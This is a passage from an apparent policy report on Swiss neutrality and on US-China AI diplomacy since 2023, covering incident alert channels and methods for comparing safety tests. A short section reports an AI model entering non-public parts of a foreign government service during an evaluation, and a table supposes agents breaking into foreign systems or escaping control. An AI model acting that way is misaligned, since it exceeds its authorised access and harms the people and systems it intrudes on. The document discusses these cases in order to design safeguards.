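Foreign reactions matter more for mediation than the text does. Before the vote, Burkhalter warned that Moscow might present a rejection as proof that Switzerland had given up its neutrality, and advised the government to prepare to defend its position abroad. Russia had already tried to influence the campaign. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, wrote that "flexible neutrality" meant no neutrality and compared Switzerland's conduct with its purchases of Nazi gold in the Second World War (Bloomberg's *Swiss to Reject Stricter Neutrality in Vote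 Russia Wants to Sway* (2026)).

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the result without criticism and quoted Cassis at length. This is weak evidence that Beijing does not object to the Swiss position. Another of Burkhalter's sources expected the outcome to change nothing for Geneva, whose larger problem is the decline of the international organisations based there.

### Crypto AG

Unlike sanctions, the Crypto AG operation was hidden from the governments it affected. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, the American and West German foreign intelligence services, secretly bought the company. They had engineers weaken many of the machines so that both agencies could read the messages. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The Washington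 Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

The operation gave the United States an advantage in several negotiations. In 1978, American officials read Egyptian messages while President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David. During the Iranian hostage crisis, both Iran and Algeria, the main go-between, used Crypto machines, so American officials often knew how Iran's government had reacted to their latest proposal. A mediator with insecure communications can reveal confidences without knowing it.

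Warning signs appeared long before 2020. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing of the secret owners, but talked to journalists about the affair after his release. In November 2020 the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had later used this knowledge to gather information itself. The defence minister learned of it only in 2019.

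No government is known to have withdrawn a mandate from Switzerland over Crypto AG. Iran had the strongest grounds to do so, because it was a customer and the Americans had read its messages for years. Yet it kept Switzerland as the protecting power for the United States after both Bühler's arrest and the revelations. It probably valued the channel more than it resented the company. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines, so the affair did not expose their secrets.

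The damage is likely to be greatest where a small state offers technology rather than a place to meet. After Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer cannot expect a foreign government to trust a secure telephone or a sealed measuring device just because it is Swiss. Both sides need to be able to examine the equipment themselves, as Britain and Norway arranged for their information barrier. A state that offers equipment should also disclose who owns the supplier and ask its own intelligence service what it knows about the company.

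### Export controls and borrowed technology

Switzerland has been on one side of a technology embargo before. In the early Cold War, the United States and its allies drew up lists of strategic goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Switzerland stayed out of the committee that managed these lists, but its industry depended on Western raw materials and machinery, which the United States could withhold. In July 1951 a Swiss official, Jean Hotz, and an American one, Harold Linder, reached an informal understanding that Switzerland would stop or limit exports of the listed goods to the East while remaining formally neutral.

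The understanding did not visibly reduce Switzerland's role. In 1953 it joined Sweden, Poland and Czechoslovakia in a commission to supervise the armistice in Korea. This was only partial evidence that both sides trusted Switzerland, because the American-led command had nominated the Swiss and the Swedes, and the communist side had nominated the other two. The following year, China and the Soviet Union came to Geneva for a major conference on Korea and Indochina, and Soviet leaders returned in 1955 for a summit with the Western powers. The Soviet leaders either did not know how closely the Swiss were following the embargo or did not think it mattered enough to give up a convenient venue.

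In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into tiers by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. Switzerland was in the second tier, which capped its purchases for 2025 to 2027 at the equivalent of about 16,500 of the newest chips. Its main public supercomputer, Alps, already used 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips, and the country's 20 largest companies could easily have used about 60% of the quota, according to estimates in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) exempted 18 foreign partners from the cap, including Norway.

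Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University told Swissinfo that Washington had favoured countries aligned with its interests. A neutral country outside NATO might be as friendly to China as to the United States. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the exempt list included Ireland, which is also outside NATO, and left out several NATO members, including Poland and Portugal. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said that the categories were hard to understand.

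The US Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to comply. By then American negotiators had come to Geneva for their talks with China. Washington was willing to negotiate in Switzerland even though it had been unwilling to sell the country unlimited chips, so trust in a country as a venue is evidently separate from trust in it as a customer for sensitive technology.

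Switzerland also buys computing services from both powers. In 2021 its government chose four American companies (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle) and China's Alibaba to supply cloud services to the federal administration. Swiss universities released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, but trained it on the Alps supercomputer, which uses American chips. Ibrahim (2026) asks in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether neutrality is still possible with this kind of dependence.

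A go-between can keep the trust of both sides if neither can use its position as a supplier to control the go-between's work. One warning sign is a contract or export licence that bars the other power's citizens from a laboratory, or requires the operator to report who uses the machines. Another is storing confidential negotiating papers on a commercial cloud, since American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Buying from both countries does not remove the risk of outside control, and may give each power a way to interfere. A host can keep the papers on equipment it controls, but it has no easy substitute for imported chips.

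The pressure to choose a side may grow as export controls expand. Simona Grano, a China specialist at the University of Zurich, told Swissinfo that Switzerland was living in an "outdated mentality" if it thought it could keep economics separate from geopolitics. If Switzerland formally adopted American controls on sales to China, Beijing would have a grievance, as Russia has had since 2022.

### The American tariff of 2025

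Switzerland was negotiating for itself when it hosted the United States and China in May 2025. It faced an extra American tariff of 31%, which President Trump had suspended until 9 July. On the eve of the talks, Swiss ministers discussed the tariff with the Americans and a revision of the Swiss-Chinese free trade agreement with the Chinese. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, hoped to send Washington a declaration of intent within two weeks, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and US agree to accelerate tariff talks*.

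The two governments did not reach a quick deal, and on 7 August 2025 a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods took effect, one of the highest the United States imposed on any country. Trump cited the American trade deficit with Switzerland. In November the two governments agreed to reduce the rate to 15%, the same as for the European Union. By then Swiss business leaders had visited Trump in the White House, and Swiss companies had promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

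Hosting a successful meeting had therefore earned Switzerland little protection. There is also no sign that the tariff was a punishment for hosting. The United States had threatened a 31% tariff before the talks, and its complaint throughout was about trade. A small state should not expect gratitude for its good offices to outweigh a powerful guest's other interests.

Switzerland is also not known to have lost any mandate because of the tariff. American and Chinese negotiators had moved on to London and Stockholm before August. American officials met a Ukrainian delegation in Geneva that November, soon after the 15% deal was agreed, and returned for talks with Iran in February 2026.

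The greater danger is what a government may promise in exchange for relief. Malaysia hosted American and Chinese trade negotiators in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. The same weekend, it signed a trade agreement with the United States that could oblige it to match some American restrictions on other countries. China expressed "grave concerns" about the agreement the following month. A state that wants to remain acceptable to both powers can offer investment or lower tariffs, but it should be much more careful with promises about export controls and sanctions.

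### China's freeze on Norway

On 8 October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer serving eleven years in prison for calling for democracy. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in who wins the prize. China still held the government responsible. It stopped high-level political contacts, suspended negotiations on a free trade agreement and tightened checks on Norwegian salmon, whose share of the Chinese market collapsed.

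Norway tried to repair relations with China. It supported China's successful application to become an observer at the Arctic Council in 2013, and its prime minister declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014. The two governments restored normal relations in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". Beijing uses that phrase for matters such as Taiwan and Tibet.

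The freeze had little effect on Norway's existing peace work, because China was not a party to it. The Colombian government and the FARC rebels, for example, opened their peace talks near Oslo in October 2012. But Norway's ministers could not get a meeting in Beijing during those six years, so Norway could hardly have offered to help in a dispute involving China, and nobody can know how many invitations it might otherwise have received.

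To end China's diplomatic freeze, Norway promised to respect China's core interests. Such a promise makes a state less free to criticise one power, and the other power may suspect the state of making further concessions in private. Norway's NATO membership probably reassures Washington on this point, but Switzerland has no such alliance.

The dispute also shows that a foreign government may not distinguish between a state and its independent institutions. A court, a university or a prize committee can provoke a great power, and a democratic government has no acceptable way to stop it. The government can explain the institution's independence before a crisis and keep working-level contacts open during one. It can also help a third party it trusts take over any talks under way.

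### Lost mandates and lost reputation

Of these episodes, only the sanctions on Russia led to documented refusals. Even there, the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from the ordinary risk that disputants say no. Stadler lists Swiss offers that the parties rejected in the Suez crisis of 1956, the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 and the Falklands war of 1982. In 2019 the United States agreed to let Switzerland represent it in Venezuela, but the Venezuelan government never approved the mandate.

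The count of lost mandates also leaves out mandates that Switzerland was never offered. Negotiators chose Turkey and Saudi Arabia for important talks on Ukraine, and Qatar for talks on the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Qatar's role in Afghanistan predates the sanctions, so competition from other hosts must explain part of the change. Russia's distrust may also help explain the choice of hosts for the Ukraine talks, but governments rarely publish which venues they rejected.

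The losses were also limited to disputes in which Russia or a close ally had a say. The United States, China and Iran all kept sending negotiators to Switzerland after 2022. A mediator's reputation seems to vary from one relationship to another, so a state that has lost one power's trust can still mediate between two others. Kydd argued that being close to one side can even help a mediator persuade that side.

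In a dispute between the United States and China, the decisions to watch are therefore those that directly affect either power, such as Swiss sanctions on China or a formal promise to follow American chip controls. Before taking such a step, a small state can privately ask both governments which of its services they would stop using. Their answers may be partly bluff, as some of Russia's objections were, but ministers could weigh the likely loss before deciding and would have time to hand over any task that one power would no longer accept from their state.

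## The US-China talks on AI since 2023

The United States and China have held one official meeting on AI in a neutral country, in Geneva in May 2024, and it achieved little. They reached their main agreements on AI at summits between their presidents, mostly in each other's countries. There is no sign that a third state mediated any of these agreements.

| Date and place | Who met | Part played by a third party | Result on AI |
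|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023, Geneva | AI company staff and Chinese experts, unofficially | A private mediation organisation convened them | None made public |
| November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | None reported | Plan for talks between government experts |
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials | Switzerland was the venue | No agreement |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Peru hosted the wider summit they were attending | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
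| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | None reported | Plan for an official AI dialogue |
| September 2026, New York | Ministers and trade negotiators | An American bank lent the rooms | American proposal for incident alerts |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | None reported | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | None reported | Verbal understanding on military AI |

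### First contacts in 2023

Experts met before officials did. In July and October 2023, staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere held confidential talks in Geneva with Chinese specialists, some of them from Tsinghua University. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known mainly for its work in the Middle East, had convened the meetings with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments. The participants discussed the dangers of advanced AI and safety research, but none of them could make commitments on behalf of a government.

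In November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from May 2026, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about setting up a channel for emergencies. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the newspaper that the Chinese leaders accepted the need for such talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

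### The official meeting in Geneva

The government experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. According to the White House, Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser to the president, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. The delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which came from six bodies, including the ministries of foreign affairs, science and industry, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

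The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, such as people losing control of a powerful AI system. Four participants later said that the Chinese dismissed these concerns as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an American attempt to hold China back. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. It announced no agreement and no second meeting.

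Americans explain the failure in different ways. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes it to the Americans bringing technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who hoped to get the export controls lifted. Several of the Chinese ministries on the White House's list are technical ones, so this account probably fits the people who did the talking better than it fits everyone in the room.

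Sullivan thinks the Chinese suspected a trap, as they would with any American proposal to limit a capability. They also found the danger of losing control rather abstract, because Chinese companies were more interested in practical uses of AI than in building a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested as it appeared. He thinks that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, and that its experts followed American research closely enough to understand the risks.

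Ryan Hass, a former American official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

These explanations are compatible. A third state could have helped with the mismatched agendas, but could have done little about a Chinese belief that the whole subject was a trap. Switzerland does not seem to have tried to do either, since the White House's statements before and after the meeting mention it only as the location.

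### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in November 2024 at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would still allow a computer to analyse radar data or suggest targets as long as a person decided whether to fire, so the commitment is narrower than *Fears of an AI breakthrough* suggests when it describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and has proposed that the two countries agree on more detailed limits.

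The promise required little of either government, because neither had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also included no means of verification. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI".

It is hard to say how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the nuclear statement. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the statement as a product of the talks. Participants described an argument about export controls, which makes a direct link doubtful, though the meeting may have helped put AI on the leaders' agenda. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest, and the two governments held no further official talks on AI risks until 2026.

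### Why the talks resumed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and gave access only to selected organisations. Officials in Washington and Beijing were alarmed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of leading American banks to discuss the banks' vulnerability, and then recommended internally that the government review new models before release. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

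The alarm may have been greater than the evidence justified. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For diplomacy, it mattered more that both governments now thought they had something to lose, since a criminal group with a powerful model could attack a bank in either country.

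Each government had other motives too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believed talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026).

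Some American experts also worried that China might stress how far behind it was in AI to win easier terms in the talks, as they believe it did when it negotiated its entry into the World Trade Organization. In the bargaining model of Hörner and colleagues, by contrast, a weak side is tempted to claim that it is strong. A government may therefore exaggerate or understate its strength, depending on which would bring it the better deal.

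### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Bessent ranked the coming talks among the three most important achievements of the visit.

The two sides had different aims for the dialogue. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported talks on high-risk subjects but warned that China would not accept rules or risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

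Nothing was signed. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, adds that the advanced chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching China in September. Bessent had predicted that the AI talks would begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. They used JPMorgan's headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. The bank lent the rooms and took no part in the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so rivals evidently do not always need a government to provide a venue.

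Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". That gave responsibility for the AI talks to officials who already knew each other from the trade rounds that began in Geneva in 2025. They were also much more senior than the experts who had met there in 2024.

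Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them were not part of the talks. China had long wanted to reopen discussion of those controls, and in 2024 its delegation had used the AI meeting to attack them. This time it discussed AI risks anyway. Li described the talks as "not bad", but the Chinese side did not say whether it accepted the alert proposal.

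Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments published separate lists of results, both of which included a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

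The lists do not match exactly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as writing that the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, and the Chinese government as writing "in" November. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. These differences are harmless in themselves, but because the two governments published parallel summaries instead of one agreed text, a more serious difference in meaning could easily go unnoticed, as it did with "non-tariff countermeasures" in the 2025 trade deal.

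The presidents also differed over how far to restrict AI. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An incident channel suited both positions because it limits neither country's AI development.

### What the incident channel still lacks

An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Xiao Qian, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, has warned that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. For instance, if an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation from Washington might keep Beijing from retaliating.

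The two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information in mid-November on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By comparison, the 1963 agreement on the Washington-Moscow hotline specified the equipment, cable route and languages.

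Commentators have compared the new channel to that hotline, but reporting an AI incident would be harder than sending a message between leaders. A private company would probably notice the incident first, and its government could warn the other side only after the company had told it. Even then, the company might be unsure what its system had done. A warning would also reveal that one of the country's leading laboratories had lost control of a system, which its government might prefer to hide. A low threshold for alerts would therefore require governments to be very candid, but a high one might delay the warning until it was too late to help.

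### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to let the two countries exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at another summit of Pacific economies, with China as both host and participant.

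Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and the Chinese account repeated that AI should always be under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The most specific result came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview:

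- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

The difference affects missile defences on some ships and bases, which can fire automatically because a person would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid this, and the second would allow it. Neither defines involvement, which could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button to approve a computer's choice. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

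The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese customers were ordering it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that the two sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade.

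It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session separately or the two governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as that session. At the start of December, the next scheduled opportunity for talks was the mid-month G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year.

### What unofficial talks contributed

Experts from both countries kept talking during the two years without official talks. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, through three American administrations. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in it, says the two governments do not trust each other on AI and the dialogue depends instead on shared interests. Both countries worry about non-state actors using AI to make biological weapons or hack into critical systems.

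Edelman argues that experts can explore ideas that officials have no time for. A serving official cannot spend a hundred hours on one subject or write fifty pages on every part of it. Hass, who also takes part, says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others suddenly moved the discussion forward.

Some of these experts' ideas later appeared on the official agenda. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, who helps to lead the Chinese side of the dialogue, proposed exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about incidents. By November Bessent was promising both. The track-two talks may not have been the source, because Biden and Xi had already discussed an emergency channel at Woodside, and Singer, who works at another American think tank, also recommended talks on testing. More certainly, the track-two talks meant that each country had people who knew the other's arguments and vocabulary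 when officials were ready to meet again.

Hass and Edelman recorded their conversation in Geneva in the summer of 2026, at a conference on AI and security organised by the UN's disarmament research institute. Edelman had just appeared on stage with Xiao. The institute gave experts from both sides a platform without trying to mediate between their governments.

The UN also chose Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. The General Assembly had created the annual meeting in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue is open to all UN members and covers only non-military uses of AI, so it could not have produced the understandings on nuclear weapons or military decisions. It also suits China better than the United States. Cai argues that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club of technological powers,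 while an American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI.

At the conference on AI and security, Edelman heard someone call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman doubts that an international organisation could keep up with the technology when national governments already struggle to. In addition, companies develop most advanced AI, but meetings between governments usually leave them out.

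### Neutral ground and changed interests

The meeting in neutral Geneva produced no agreement, while the summits of 2026 produced several without any visible outside help. This is weak evidence that neutral ground is useless for talks on AI, because it rests on a single meeting in Geneva and much else had changed by 2026.

Above all, China had more reason to talk. Sullivan said in May 2026 that the Chinese leaders' "level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had begun testing models for extreme risks, and that a founder of Anthropic found its results similar to his own company's. American policy had also shifted. The administration had seen AI mainly as a race to win, but it now wanted a channel to its main rival.

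The people and the agenda were different too. In 2024, advisers and mid-ranking officials met months before an election that could, and did, replace the American administration. In 2026, a Treasury Secretary and a vice premier with direct access to their presidents did the preparatory work. The Americans also made a narrower request, that the two countries warn each other about incidents, which requires less agreement than deciding how dangerous AI might become. Any of these changes could explain the better result, and the 2026 officials might have done just as well in Geneva.

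The results of 2026 are also modest. They consist of a dialogue with no published agenda, a channel with no published rules and a verbal understanding that one participant described in two ways. Two governments can agree on that much without a mediator, but they might want help when they have to settle the details.

A go-between may also have helped in private, since confidential help can take years to become public. The known record supports only the narrower conclusion that a neutral venue was not enough in Geneva in 2024, and that the two governments did not need one in 2026. The Geneva meeting most obviously lacked preparation. In 2026 the two governments did the preparation themselves, in a borrowed bank building four days before Xi arrived at the White House.

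## What a neutral state could do for US-China talks on AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had published no rules for either. A neutral state could host expert meetings, provide a backup channel for these warnings, draft common definitions, compare safety tests, or offer a site for rehearsing inspections of chips and data centres. Hosting meetings would be the easiest of these but is probably the least needed.

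### A venue for working-level experts

The US and Chinese officials and engineers who test AI models, and who would have to respond to an alert, lack regular contact with each other, although their governments have plenty of places to meet. Ministers led the 2026 talks, and they cannot spend a week discussing how to measure how well a model can hack.

A host would need a quiet building and the preparation that the 2024 meeting in Geneva lacked. It would also have to include private companies, which employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Singer wants the US government to work closely with these companies on the talks, partly so that nobody accidentally reveals trade secrets or security information. Company engineers are not diplomats, so the host should settle their legal protection in advance.

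Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting the talks with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Experts may not need a joint text. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, each government announced a restraint that it favoured anyway. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Experts could prepare more parallel statements of this kind without a mediator.

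Either government would probably refuse a host that wanted to sit in on the talks, invited other countries or announced the meeting. Washington would also refuse an agenda that linked safety to chip sales. Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades "chips for safety", and American negotiators kept export controls out of the September 2026 talks. If the experts are content to meet alternately in the United States and China, a neutral state mainly offers them a building that neither side's security service controls.

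### A reserve route for incident alerts

An incident channel can fail even when the equipment works, because one side may choose not to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Neither government has published an explanation of what happens if the other does not answer on their AI incident channel.

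A state with embassies in both capitals could provide a second route:

1. The sender tries the direct line and waits for an agreed time, such as 15 minutes.
2. If nobody answers, it sends the same encrypted message, with the same serial number, to the third state's duty desk.
3. The duty officer records the time and forwards the message without being able to read it.
4. The recipient confirms that the message has arrived, but does not have to reply.

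The serial number keeps the recipient from mistaking one incident for two. The last step lets a government that refuses to talk to its rival accept a message from a third party, as Iran did from Switzerland in January 2020.

A neutral state would need staff on duty day and night, regular drills and, after the Crypto AG affair, equipment that both powers could inspect.

The main objection is that the arrangement could compromise secrecy. Even if the duty officer cannot read a message, they can tell from its timing that something has gone wrong, and the next day's news might reveal which company was responsible. Drills at irregular hours, with messages of the same length as real ones, would make a genuine alert harder to recognise. A government might also worry that a reserve route would give its rival an excuse to ignore the main one. The arrangement is cheap enough to be worthwhile, but only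 once the direct channel it backs up has staff and rules.

### A draft of definitions and alert thresholds

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. A recent case shows the difficulty. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted to know, but a rule requiring alerts only for serious harm would not have covered the incident. Three plausible thresholds for a warning give different answers when applied to hypothetical incidents of this type.

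| Incident | Known harm in the other country | Unauthorised entry into the other country's systems | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters a foreign health ministry's server and takes nothing | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| An agent shuts down a foreign power company's billing system | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| A company loses control of an agent for an hour, inside its own network | No alert | No alert | Alert |
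| Criminals steal a model that can write attack software | No alert until they use it | No alert until they use it | Unclear |

A neutral drafter could use such cases to apply Roger Fisher's single-text method. The drafter would give both governments the same twenty invented incidents and ask each, in private, which it would want to hear about and which it would be willing to report. The answers would probably show that each government wants warnings it would hesitate to give. The drafter could then write a reporting threshold for the incidents they agree on and show both sides which ones are still in dispute.

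The work needs a small team of lawyers and engineers who read both English and Chinese. They would also have to work through differences in basic vocabulary, since the two governments use different names for the technology.

China might refuse a draft that relied on American categories. The United States, which rejects centralised international control of AI, might suspect that a neutral draft was the beginning of a treaty. Both might also prefer vague wording, because a clear threshold would force them to admit embarrassing failures. The third state can reduce these fears by calling the text a working paper and giving it only to the two governments. Outside help would be most useful now in drafting this text, because the work requires few resources and the two governments have already misunderstood each other's wording in the Geneva trade deal of 2025.

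### Comparing safety tests

Each government has reasons to distrust the other's tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington takes little comfort from a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests without seeing trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training the model.

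A dangerous-capability test gives a model a series of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer, and counts how many it completes. The safest way to start would be for a laboratory in each country to run the same test on a model that anyone can download, since neither would reveal anything about a secret model. If their scores differed by more than chance could explain, the cause would be how they ran the test, such as the instructions, tools or time they gave the model.

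Comparing each side's own best model is harder. Suppose both sides run the same 200 tasks and seal their results with a neutral laboratory:

1. Each side writes its results in a file, adds a long random number and computes a digital fingerprint of the file. This is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. Each side sends the laboratory only the fingerprint.
3. Once the laboratory has both fingerprints, each side sends its file.
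4. The laboratory computes the fingerprints again and checks that they match.

Neither side can then change its score after learning the other's. The file includes a random number because a test with 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores. If the file contained only the score, anyone with its fingerprint could try every possible score until one matched.

When the laboratory opens the files, it finds that one model completed 30 tasks (15%) and the other 40 (20%). The second model looks more dangerous, but the difference may be due to which tasks happened to be in the test. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the gap between these two rates, it is:

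√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The gap of 5 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 19% of comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires a gap of more than about 1.96 standard errors.

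A small test can also miss a real difference. The table shows how often the laboratory would find a significant difference if the models' true success rates were 15% and 20%.

| Tasks for each side | Standard error | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 points | 26% |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 46% |
| 900 | 1.8 points | 80% |

Reliable detection therefore takes about 900 tasks per side. The tasks have to differ from one another, because a model that completes one task will usually complete near-copies of it. With 200 tasks, the laboratory could reliably detect only a much larger gap, of about 11 points. It has to explain this before it opens the files, or each government will interpret the result to suit itself.

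The laboratory could learn more from the same 200 tasks if it knew which ones each model had completed. Suppose both models completed the same 20 tasks, the first alone completed another 10, and the second alone completed another 20. Only the 30 tasks on which they differed help show which model is more capable, and a split of 20 to 10 is about 1.8 standard errors from an even one. This is stronger evidence than the two totals give, though still not quite statistically significant. But a task-by-task record reveals each model's weak points, so the laboratory would have to keep it from the other side.

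### What the laboratory may see

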